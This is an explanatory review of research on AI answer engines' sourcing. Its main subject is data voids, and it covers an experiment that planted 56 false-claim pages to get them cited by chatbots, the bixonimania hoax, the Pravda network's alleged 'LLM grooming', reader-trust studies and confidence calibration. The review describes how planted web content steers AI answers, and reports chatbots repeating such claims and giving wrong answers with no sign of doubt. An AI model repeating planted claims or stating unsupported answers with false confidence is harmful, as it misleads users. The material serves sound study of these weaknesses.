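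No published audit appears to count the independent sources behind each claim. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) examines which websites the two companies' answers display, but leaves checking whether those websites support individual claims to future work. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how pages get into AI answers, lists tone, accurate attribution and factual support as things audits should cover, but does not list the independence of sources.

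Narayanan Venkit and colleagues came closest to measuring how many independent sources support an AI answer. They checked every statement against every source the system listed, so their data could show how many pages support each statement. They didn't report that count, and it would still treat copies of the same material as separate sources.

Their measure of necessary sources can't replace it. A high score means that the sources overlap little, so many statements may depend on only one page. The researchers treat this as a good result because it spares readers redundant links, but some of those links could corroborate a statement. A low score is ambiguous as well, because the sources may confirm each other or may support very little. Perplexity scored 6%, and its sources supported almost none of its statements. The algorithm named in the paper also solves a slightly different problem.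 If two pages each support the same two statements, either page would be enough, but the algorithm may count both as necessary.

Another of their results suggests that answer engines can also omit citations to sources that support a claim. When GPT-5 with web search listed a source that supported a statement, it cited that source for the statement only 18% of the time. A reader might see one link beside a claim, or none, when several of the listed pages supported it. The number of links beside a claim can therefore understate its support as well as overstate it.

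A proper count would start with all the pages that support a claim and group those that share an origin. Auditors could look for copied wording and links to the same report, and compare publication dates. This would be slow, and many pages don't cite their sources. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that some of the pages answer engines cite are AI-written. The origins of those pages' information are even harder to trace.

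The auditors would also have to search beyond the cited pages, because a claim with one link may be supported by thousands of other reports, as the Euro 2024 result is, or by none, as the hot-dog ranking was when it first appeared.

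## What happens when only one page covers the question?

The missing coverage behind Google's advice to eat rocks is an example of a data void, a term Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing coined in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) contrasts "basketball", which many people search for and write about, with "underwater basket weaving", which far fewer people search for or write about. Most data voids are harmless until something prompts people to search for the topic.

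In November 2017, there was a mass shooting at a church in Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas. Before officials had released reliable information, people published false claims that Antifa and other left-wing groups were responsible, and searches for the town's name returned those claims.

Anyone who saw those results had some clues that the information was poor. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe et al., 2026) points out that a list of links shows an odd mix of blogs and fringe forums, and the absence of any reputable outlet. A written answer doesn't show readers who hasn't covered the subject. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, since the researchers didn't show readers both formats. Ordinary search can hide the problem too, as featured snippets did. Warning banners like Google's could help, but *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh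 et al., 2025) notes that search engines use them inconsistently.

### Fifty-six planted pages

Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested how answer engines behave when somebody deliberately fills a void. They drafted 90 false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, then dropped those that might cause harm or didn't create a real void, which left 56. One claim, tied to the 2026 Singapore Airshow, was that small aircraft are always red. Another was about "algorithmic sanctuary zones", spaces where sensors and automated decisions are switched off. For others, the team gave an obsolete term a new meaning, renamed a familiar idea or made up a conspiracy, such as governments using 5G towers to move people to the countryside.

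The team published one AI-written article for each claim and took them all down after the experiment. While the articles were online, the team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a short question about each claim. They asked every question in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 responses.

Before publishing the articles, they tried 23 of the questions on ChatGPT. It denied the claim in 17 cases and related it to a real concept in the other six. Once the articles were online, planted content appeared in 156 of the 504 responses, or 31%.

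That percentage depends partly on how many hard-to-find pages the researchers included. They used host sites with low, medium and high visibility to search engines, and the 15 pages on low-visibility sites never appeared in an answer. Without those pages, the figure is 42.3%. Results also varied widely between claims. Eight of the more visible pages never appeared either, while one, which claimed that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, appeared in all nine responses to its question. Questions that assumed a conspiracy were the least likely to bring up a planted page. The researchers suspect that such questions trigger the models' safeguards, but they didn't test this.

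### Cited is not the same as endorsed

The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the response cited the planted page (144 responses), used its content without a link (5) or only listed the page among the sources (7). A response that cited the page to question it also counted. The 31% therefore measures how often planted material reached the user, not how often the chatbot endorsed it.

Of the 149 responses that cited or used a page, 40 (26.8%) included some warning or hedge, such as a remark that the claim was unverified or that mainstream outlets didn't confirm it. The other 109, or 22% of all responses, had none.

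Even some of those 109 may not have misled anyone. If someone coins a term on a web page, that page is a good source for what its author means by it. An answer that uses the page to define "algorithmic sanctuary zones" is wrong only if it implies that such zones exist or that other people use the term. Guerra and colleagues didn't report how many answers made that mistake and didn't ask readers what they believed afterwards.

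The user's tone made more difference to the warnings than to whether planted content appeared:

| Tone of the question | Responses with planted content | Warnings among those that cited or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 57 of 168 (34%) | 14 of 55 (25%) |
| Neutral | 52 of 168 (31%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Sceptical | 47 of 168 (28%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |

Answers to sceptical questions were significantly more likely to include a warning, though most still lacked one. Questions that simply asked what something is, probably the most common kind, got the fewest warnings. Gemini included a warning in 18% of the relevant responses, compared with 33% for ChatGPT and 31% for Sonar Pro.

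### What the sample could not detect

The drop from 34% to 28% in the middle column was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the three chatbots. Tone and choice of chatbot may still affect whether planted content appears, because with only 56 voids the study could rule out effects that double or halve the odds, but not smaller ones. Halving the odds would bring a 31% rate down to about 18%. The study could easily have missed a reduction to 25%, which would still be worth having.

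The experiment also had no comparison group of well-covered topics, so it can't show how much the lack of other coverage contributed. A fair comparison would be hard to arrange because it might mean planting false claims about a topic like vaccines. The team didn't test several pages that back each other up, which would create the appearance of corroboration.

The 31% also applies only to people who ask about the planted claim. Google and OpenAI made a similar point about Germain's hot-dog ranking. Guerra and colleagues assume that something has already prompted the question. In their example, a parent reads on a forum that Ulvexa, a fictional supplement, helped somebody's child, then asks a chatbot whether it is safe. A parent could realistically come to ask about a supplement this way. They would feel that they had checked the claim, even if the forum poster had also written the only page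 about it.

### A disease that doesn't exist

An earlier hoax stayed online long enough to reach a medical journal. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how information gets from the web into language models. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes inventing bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about it.

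The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name roughly means "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and the methods section said that the entire paper was made up. The summary at the top of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), was much more convincing. Although the three named authors don't exist, the summary described bixonimania as "a recently identified dermatological condition" and reported a randomized trial with fifty participants. A system that read only this summary could have missed the jokes, but outsiders don't know which parts the chatbots used.

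By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on reporting by Nature. Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. The second preprint didn't appear until May 6, so Copilot's answer can't have relied on it. Osmanovic Thunström designed the hoax to show how training data shapes a model, but Copilot answered so soon after the first posts that it probably found them through a web search.

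Some of the questions named the disease, which made the answers much more likely to mention it. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot began with conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other conditions and mentioned long hours at a screen. She doesn't say how many times she repeated the test, so the case shows that chatbots can make this error but not how often.

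The claim then passed into the scientific literature. In November 2024, the journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. In it, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra wrote that bixonimania was "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure". They left out a hedge, as language models also do. According to the second preprint's summary, researchers had only *hypothesized* such a link.

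Cureus retracted the article 16 months later because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. *Retraction* (2026) records that Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra disagreed with the decision. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article had meanwhile made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. This is plausible, since a peer-reviewed journal looks like a better source than a blog, but she offers no before-and-after comparison.

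By then a reader could have found two blog posts, two preprints and a journal article that mentioned bixonimania, all of which traced back to Osmanovic Thunström's team. The journal article had real authors and real patients, but it only repeated the claim from one of the preprints. Its authors are unlikely to have read that preprint closely, so they would probably have cited it whether or not the disease existed. Better material has since appeared, including a Wikipedia article on the hoax.

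### Russian propaganda: flooding or missing coverage?

Researchers disagree about whether something similar is happening on a far larger scale. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers removed the network's sites from their training data. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, warned that the network seemed intended to influence AI models rather than human readers, a practice the nonprofit called "LLM grooming".

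A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had tested ten chatbots on 15 false narratives the network had spread. In the report, which the AI Incident Database has archived, NewsGuard found that the chatbots repeated the narratives in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to four chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok) from Britain and Switzerland, repeating each question to allow for random variation. Of the 416 responses, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site.

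The two results are hard to compare. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions or its scoring rules, and that it chose obscure questions designed to get around safeguards. They also say it counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that identified it as disinformation. But their own test was small and included only five questions from NewsGuard's report.

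Alyukov and colleagues' main evidence is which questions led to Pravda links. Of the 34 responses with links, 20 came from five questions that closely matched obscure Pravda stories, for instance about biological laboratories in Armenia. The other 14 came from NewsGuard's five questions, which were also very specific. The three questions about well-known claims that reputable outlets had already debunked produced no links. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites because nothing better covers the subject, and that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions.

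The pattern suggests that good coverage keeps Pravda links out of answers, but it is weaker evidence against deliberate flooding. A network that publishes millions of articles will end up with the only page on many obscure subjects, even if it never aims for them. Flooding would then produce pages that AI systems cite because of data voids. Riddle, a site that covers Russian affairs, similarly argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda translates pro-Kremlin material of every kind. This counts against careful targeting, but not against publishing everything and seeing what AI systems cite.

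Links are also a poor guide to where the false answers came from. Only four of the 21 false answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about two-thirds of the false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. If a model had absorbed Pravda's claims in training, it could repeat them without linking to anything, and counting links would not reveal it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that they also can't entirely rule out that the models simply made the claims up.

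*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a later audit for the research organisation ISD, examined 300 chatbot responses in five languages. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 18% of them, but only two links led to sites in the Pravda network. The questions covered subjects that news organisations report on constantly, such as NATO, peace talks and military recruitment in Ukraine. Missing coverage therefore can't easily explain the whole result, although Maristany de las Casas thinks it may account for some of the differences between topics.

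The wording of the question mattered more. Neutral questions led to state-attributed sources 11% of the time, compared with 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian position. Someone who asks for sources on Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks is asking for material that Russian state media are likely to provide. An answer can also cite a source without presenting its claim as true. ISD concluded that outsiders lack the data to tell whether large-scale grooming is happening.

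The evidence fits data voids better than a successful takeover of chatbots' general knowledge, but it doesn't show much about what the network's operators intended. The cause affects what companies should do. Blocking known propaganda sites, as the TildeOpen developers did for training, is a sensible precaution whatever the operators' aims, but on a subject that nobody else covers, a search engine that blocks one bad page may return another. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines pass their data-void warnings on to chatbots and work with news organisations to fill the gaps. Guerra and colleagues also want thinly supported claims flagged in answers, but they warn against dismissing every claim with few sources, because a niche subject or a minority view may also have only one legitimate page.

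## Do people notice how an answer is sourced?

Guerra and colleagues got planted claims into almost a third of chatbot answers but didn't test whether people would believe the claims. Thin sourcing does little harm if readers see that an answer depends on one odd page and discount it. For more than 70 years, psychologists have studied how people treat sources, and several recent experiments have used featured snippets and AI answers.

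### Sources that people notice and then forget

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports the best-known early experiment, in which students read identical articles attributed to different sources. An article about atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, the students discounted articles from sources they distrusted. Four weeks later, according to the textbook summary in Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, the less credible sources had changed as many minds as the credible ones.

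Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a paper on fake-news warnings, gives the usual explanation that people remember a message but lose the connection between it and their reason for doubting it. The effect proved hard to reproduce, and by the 1970s some psychologists wanted to abandon the idea. In 1988 Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues showed that the effect appears fairly reliably when people read the message first and learn afterwards that they shouldn't trust it. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín also found that the effect is stronger in this order.

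Answer engines usually put the link after the claim. This order favours a sleeper effect, in which a claim becomes more persuasive as readers forget their doubts about its source. But the effect requires readers to have doubted the source in the first place. If they never look at the link, the claim can persuade them from the start.

Judging a source is also a skill. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page and judge it by its logo, layout and references. The fact-checkers left almost at once and opened new tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, and they reached better conclusions in less time. Historians evaluate documents for a living, so care and education alone don't seem to produce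 this habit. A reader who follows a link in an AI answer and judges the page by its appearance is using the same approach as the historians and students.

### Four reports from one expert

A careful reader should give copied reports little extra weight, even when an answer links to several of them. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people do this.

In the first experiment, 240 US adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy and then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, another read four that all cited the same expert, and a third read only one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article. Compared with the group that read one optimistic article, agreement was 15 points higher in the group that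 read four different experts and 13 points higher in the group that read the same expert four times.

Participants hadn't simply missed the names, which the researchers had printed in blue and underlined like links. When asked afterwards, people in every group picked out the experts they had read about far more often than guessing would allow. The researchers then varied the experiment:

| What participants read | Rise from four separate sources | Rise from one source cited four times |
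|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles, counting only people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
| News articles on a bear at a local school | 23 points | 4 points |

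The essays tested whether people assume journalists have vetted the expert. Students have less expertise than journalists, so their agreement should have counted for less, but the result hardly changed.

Before the fourth experiment, participants compared the two situations in the abstract. Half thought articles citing separate sources were more believable, 16% preferred a shared source and 33% saw no difference. In the experiment, the half who found separate sources more believable showed a gap of six points between the two kinds of agreement, which wasn't statistically significant. Yousif and colleagues stress that even these people gave both kinds about the same weight, but that is a little strong, because the comparison involved only 79 people and could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

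The bear experiment shows that people don't just count articles. Four articles quoting the same student who had seen a bear were barely more convincing to readers than one article. Four students who had each seen it were much more persuasive.

### When people do tell the difference

Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) suggested why participants treated claims about bears and economies differently in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021). Four students who saw a bear obviously used their own eyes, whereas four economists may all have used the same government figures. Participants may have understood that independence matters but had no reason to assume the economists' sources were independent.

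The team tested this by telling people where the experts' conclusions came from. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), the university's account of the work, describes three experiments. The first reproduced the original result with articles about an invented tax policy. But when participants in a new condition learned that the experts had used different data and methods, they found several experts more persuasive than one expert repeated. In the second experiment, 200 people read social media posts about polls in a fictional election. When the posts made clear that the pollsters had collected their data separately, people gave several polls more weight than one poll reported several times. A third experiment with 365 people had the same result.

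This reply explains why four economists might count for no more than one, but not why four articles about one economist counted for more than one article. The UNSW team also found that participants gave some weight to repetition even when they knew the source was the same. Connor Desai suggests two possible reasons. Repetition may make a claim familiar, and familiar claims feel true. Or people may infer that so many reporters chose this expert because the expert is especially good. That inference can be sound, as Coady argued about people who are good at choosing their sources.

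Other experiments have had mixed results. *Social influence and informational independence*, a study of 200 people, found that participants ignored whether the opinions they saw shared a source. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which separate experts persuaded people slightly more on average, but only 23% of participants consistently preferred them.

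Most of this research used only three or four repetitions. Connor Desai and colleagues showed people up to ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops, from ten different news outlets. Each post cited a new expert for one group, while nearly all cited the same expert for the other. Confidence rose about equally in both groups over the first few posts, then kept rising in the group that saw new experts and levelled off in the other. A second experiment with posts against the crops produced the same pattern. The researchers excluded people who misremembered how many experts were cited, so the results describe readers who noticed the sources.

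An AI answer rarely has ten links beside one claim, so readers will usually see few enough that repetition persuades them about as well as corroboration. Every article or post in these experiments named the original expert, and some of the UNSW participants also learned how each source had reached its conclusion, but an answer engine's citations give readers neither piece of information.

### One snippet against nine other results

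Featured snippets at least make it obvious that there is only one source. *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) measured how snippets affect people's beliefs. The researchers asked each of 96 people in Britain four medical questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether sealants prevent tooth decay, whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether traction relieves lower back pain. Most people in an earlier survey had been unsure of the answers, which the researchers took from systematic reviews of the medical evidence.

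Participants answered a yes-or-no question, looked at a page of ten search results, rated each result's credibility and then answered again. Five of the results on every page supported the right answer. One page had only ordinary results. On the other three, the top result was a snippet that was correct, incorrect or opposed to the participant's first answer.

| Top of the results page | Right answers before | Right answers after |
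|---|---|---|
| Ordinary result | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| Correct snippet | 60.4% | 75.0% |
| Incorrect snippet | 62.5% | 32.3% |
| Snippet that contradicted the participant | 60.4% | 54.2% |

An incorrect snippet halved the share of people who were right, even though half the results on the page supported the correct answer.

Bink and colleagues report that all four changes were statistically significant, but they seem to have counted each participant ten times, once for every search result. Their test statistic for the incorrect snippet is 225.73, but the maximum possible with 96 people is 96. Working backwards from the published numbers gives 33 people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after the incorrect snippet and four who switched the other way, a difference far too large to be chance. After the correct snippet, 24 people switched to the right answer and ten to the wrong one,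 which is also significant. The other two changes are small enough to be chance.

The last row of the table is misleading. Overall accuracy hardly moved when the snippet contradicted people, but this snippet changed more answers than any other condition in the experiment. Of the 96 people who saw it, 52 changed their answer, compared with 24 when there was no snippet. Of these 52, 29 had been right and 23 had been wrong, so the effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out.

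People also became more confident after reading either snippet. Average confidence rose from 3.36 to 4.89 on a seven-point scale after the incorrect snippet, and also reached 4.89 after the correct one. Participants rated incorrect snippets as more credible than correct ones (8.53 compared with 6.83 on an 11-point scale). This difference may be due to how the snippets happened to be worded, since the experiment used only one correct and one incorrect snippet for each question.

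Participants paid attention to who had published a page. They gave high ratings to pages from institutions such as the National Health Service and low ratings to pages from sites such as eBay, whether or not the page supported the right answer. But when they definitely judged a result credible or not credible, their verdict matched its correctness only about 48% of the time, no better than chance. A publisher's reputation is normally a useful guide, but it was less useful here than in an ordinary search because the researchers had chosen equal numbers of correct and incorrect results.

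The participants couldn't open any of the pages. Some might have discovered the error if they could have, so the 30-point fall may overstate the effect of a wrong snippet on a determined searcher. It is probably more accurate for people who read only the top of the page.

### Does a citation make people look?

Numbered citations give readers a way to check a written answer. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people use them to do so. On one day in March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own into a website. ChatGPT wrote answers of up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each one from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, some saw answers with one citation and some saw answers with five. The researchers' software found the cited pages after ChatGPT had written each answer,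 by searching Google for its text, so ChatGPT hadn't used those pages.

Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was statistically significant, but the increase from one to five was not, even though a reader might reasonably expect five sources to be better than one. Participants may have taken any citation as a sign that the answer was based on a source.

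Each citation appeared as a number, and the page's address appeared only when the participant moved the mouse over the number. People did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.77%. That figure overstates how often people would check the source itself, because reading an address is much less work than opening the page. Still, 42% of the people who saw citations looked at one at least once. People shown five citations were more likely to do so (59 of 101) than people shown one (24 of 96).

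For 87 of the participants, the citations were random, taken from links the software had found for other people's questions. In the researchers' statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust. But the 0.13 comes from subtracting one estimate from another, and they don't show a separate test of whether it differs from zero. Their model also treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

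The gap between relevant and random citations is hard to explain, because people who didn't move the mouse over a citation saw the same citation numbers in both cases. If people checked citations on only about a tenth of answers, the scores for those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points each to lower the average by 0.27. But answers whose random citations people did check averaged 7.55, only slightly below the average for answers with no citations. Some of the difference between the groups was therefore probably due to chance.

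People who looked at citations also trusted the answers less. The researchers interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone partly consists in not monitoring them. On this view, people checked because they were already doubtful. The data would also fit the opposite order, in which looking at a source made people doubtful. However, people who uncovered a random citation trusted the following answers no less than before, which suggests that looking had little lasting effect.

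### A larger test with broken links

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run in March and April 2024 with 4,927 US adults who broadly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read Google's AI-written answers to the same nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Li and Aral kept the text constant and changed what surrounded it. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the average of the five ratings gave a trust score from 1 to 7.

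Adding reference links raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121. Both effects were statistically significant but small. The increase in trust was 1.5% of the scale's range.

Participants in the reference group also saw three answers in which the researchers had replaced one good link with either a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.021 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.05. The other links in those answers were good, so the result shows that people don't react to one bad link, but not how they would react if every link were bad.

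Participants could hardly have reacted to a bad link without clicking it. Li and Aral counted all clicks on each page, including those needed to fill in the ratings. Pages with references averaged about 0.33 more clicks than pages without them, so people probably opened at most about one link for every three answers. They also spent about six seconds longer on pages with references. Because participants clicked most on the first question, the researchers checked whether people who got a bad link there became more suspicious, and found no evidence that they did.

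The experiment also tested highlighting statements in green if Google had found similar content on the web, and in orange if it had found conflicting content or none. Participants who saw the highlighting trusted the answers 0.157 points less than those who saw plain text. Li and Aral interpret this as showing that revealing uncertainty generally lowers trust, whether the system's confidence is high or low. But trust was 0.338 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for those with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the fall in trust came from the orange-only answers.

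That would be good news. The researchers had put orange on claims for which they had verified conflicting evidence, and readers should trust such claims less. The highlighted group saw a warning without having to click on anything, which may be why it moved them more than a broken link did. (How hedged wording affects what people then do is a separate question.)

### Clicks in real searches

People in experiments are paid to read and know that researchers are watching, so they may check sources more than usual. The Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits with a summary.

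Google shows AI summaries for some kinds of search more than others, and people may click less on those searches anyway, for example when a one-line answer is all they need. Agarwal and Sen controlled for this with a randomised field experiment, which Xu and colleagues cite in their audit of AI Overviews. In the experiment, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%, but users didn't report being more satisfied. Xu and colleagues also cite Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, who estimated that AI Overviews cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

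People who click less aren't necessarily checking less. Before AI Overviews, people often had to open a page to get an answer, and many read one page and believed it. But they still saw the page, which people who read only the Overview don't, even if they are as careful as before.

The 1% in Pew's data and the 9.77% in Ding and colleagues' experiment aren't directly comparable, because the first measures visits to a linked page and the second mouse movements. But both imply that most people who read an answer with citations never find out what the cited page is like.

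### Saying you trust an answer and acting on it

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what someone does with an answer. People in a hurry can rely on an answer they don't much trust, and people can also trust an answer and still ask a doctor. The experiments above measured different things, which affects how much one can conclude from them.

Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, but note that higher trust hasn't always led to more reliance in other research. Li and Aral also relied mainly on ratings. They write that trust "predicts behavior", because people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it and clicked more. But each extra point of trust was associated with only about one second less on a page where people typically spent most of a minute, and trust explained around 0.1% of the variation in time. Stated trust is therefore almost useless for predicting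 how carefully someone will read an answer.

The snippet experiment came closer to measuring reliance, since it recorded whether people adopted the snippet's answer. It also produced by far the largest effect, perhaps partly because Bink and colleagues changed what the top result claimed, while the other two teams changed only the links or colours around an unchanged text. But people who give a new answer in an online study may not act on it, for example by buying melatonin or cancelling a dental appointment. There seems to be good evidence that a wrong answer changes beliefs, but much less about how often those beliefs lead to harmful decisions.

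### When is it reasonable not to check?

Nobody can check everything they read, and low checking rates don't prove that people are being foolish. A check is worth making when its likely benefit is greater than its cost:

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check would reveal it × harm from acting on the error > cost of checking

If 9% of answers are wrong, as Oumi found for AI Overviews on difficult questions, and a two-minute check reveals half of the errors, then checking 100 answers would take 200 minutes and catch four or five mistakes, or about one every 44 minutes. Spending that long to catch an error is easily justified for the dose of a drug, but not for a film's release date.

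When an answer relies on a single source, comparing it with the linked page reveals almost nothing, as with the hot-dog ranking. Finding out who wrote the page takes longer but is more likely to expose the problem. A reader may therefore be right that opening the link isn't worth the trouble and still be badly informed.

People can also learn from experience whether to trust a system, but only on subjects where they discover the truth. Someone who relies on an AI answer for a shop's opening hours soon finds out if it was wrong, but may never find out if an answer saying that a supplement has no side effects was wrong. Even a long record of correct opening hours is poor evidence that the system is right about supplements.

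There is little sign that people check more often when an answer needs it. Ding and colleagues sorted questions into political, factual and complex ones and found no significant difference in how often participants looked at the citations. The participants had nothing at stake, and might have been more selective if some questions had affected their health or money.

In the snippet experiment, the people least sure of their answers were the easiest to mislead. After reading an incorrect snippet, 80.4% of them gave the wrong answer, compared with 43.8% of those who had been confident. It makes sense for people who don't know an answer to defer to a source that seems to have it. They are also the most likely to search and the least able to recognize a bad answer from its content alone.

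## Can an answer state how certain it should be?

People who can't judge an answer from its content could still use it sensibly if it came with an honest estimate of how likely it was to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, an answer engine is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements are true.

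### Scoring stated confidence

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way to score weather forecasts that AI researchers now use to score answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each answer's stated probability of being true and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better.

Suppose an answer engine gives 100 single-source answers, of which 70 are true. If it states 95% confidence every time, each true answer scores 0.0025 and each false one 0.9025, for an average of 0.2725. If it states 70% every time, the scores are 0.09 and 0.49, and the average falls to 0.21, the lowest that any single confidence level would give.

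But an engine that always states 70% doesn't help readers tell which 30 answers to doubt. Suppose it could separate 50 ordinary claims, of which 45 are true, from 50 surprising ones, of which 25 are true. Stating 90% for the ordinary claims and 50% for the surprising ones would lower the score to 0.17.

Two other measures separate these abilities. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. It is 0.25 for the engine that always states 95%, and zero for both the engine that always states 70% and the one that sorts its claims. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An engine can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't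 distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as with the engine that always states 70%.

### Sure of the page or sure of the claim?

Whether Germain's post ranked him first is one question, and whether the ranking was true is another.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep the two questions apart. They call a claim faithful if the retrieved text supports it and factual if it is true, and they combine the two like this:

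probability that the claim is true = (probability that the text supports it × probability that it is true if so) + (probability that the text doesn't support it × probability that it is true anyway)

Suppose a model is 98% sure that a page makes a claim, and 60% of the claims on pages like it are true. If unsupported claims are true 40% of the time, the claim has about a 60% chance of being true. An answer engine that stated the claim with 98% confidence would be badly overconfident, because 98% is only the probability that the page makes the claim.

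The hard part is working out a figure such as 60%. For long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues start with the probability the model assigns to a claim's wording given the retrieved text, then adjust it using examples already labelled true or false. But a model will usually assign a high probability to a claim that a page states outright, whether or not the page is right. The retrieved text in their examples came from Wikipedia, so the adjusted figures would probably be too high for claims taken from a personal website.

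### How often answer engines express doubt

Columbia University's Tow Center tested whether answer engines report when they can't find something. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (CJR, March 2025), researchers gave eight engines 200 excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify each excerpt's article, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

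ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signalled doubt 15 times and never declined to answer, so it gave at least 119 wrong answers without any sign of doubt. Some publishers had blocked its crawler, which may explain why it couldn't find their articles but not why it named other articles instead. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, both paid products, got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, mainly because they declined less often.

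Newer systems seem to express doubt more often, though the evidence comes from different tasks. In the 2026 experiment by Guerra and colleagues, about 27% of the answers that used a planted page included a warning or hedge, compared with 7.5% of ChatGPT's answers in the Tow Center test. NPR found in August 2026 that chatbots mostly debunked foreign propaganda, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The same month, Full Fact reported that several models repeated misinformation even after it published checks of the claims. Neither NPR's nor Full Fact's results show whether the systems expressed the right amount of doubt.

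*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) comes closer, with a test of how models handle conflicts between retrieved text and what they learned in training. It groups the answers of two systems, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, by the hedge each answer contained:

| Wording | Qwen: answers | Qwen: correct | Llama: answers | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
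| "I believe" or "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No such words | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

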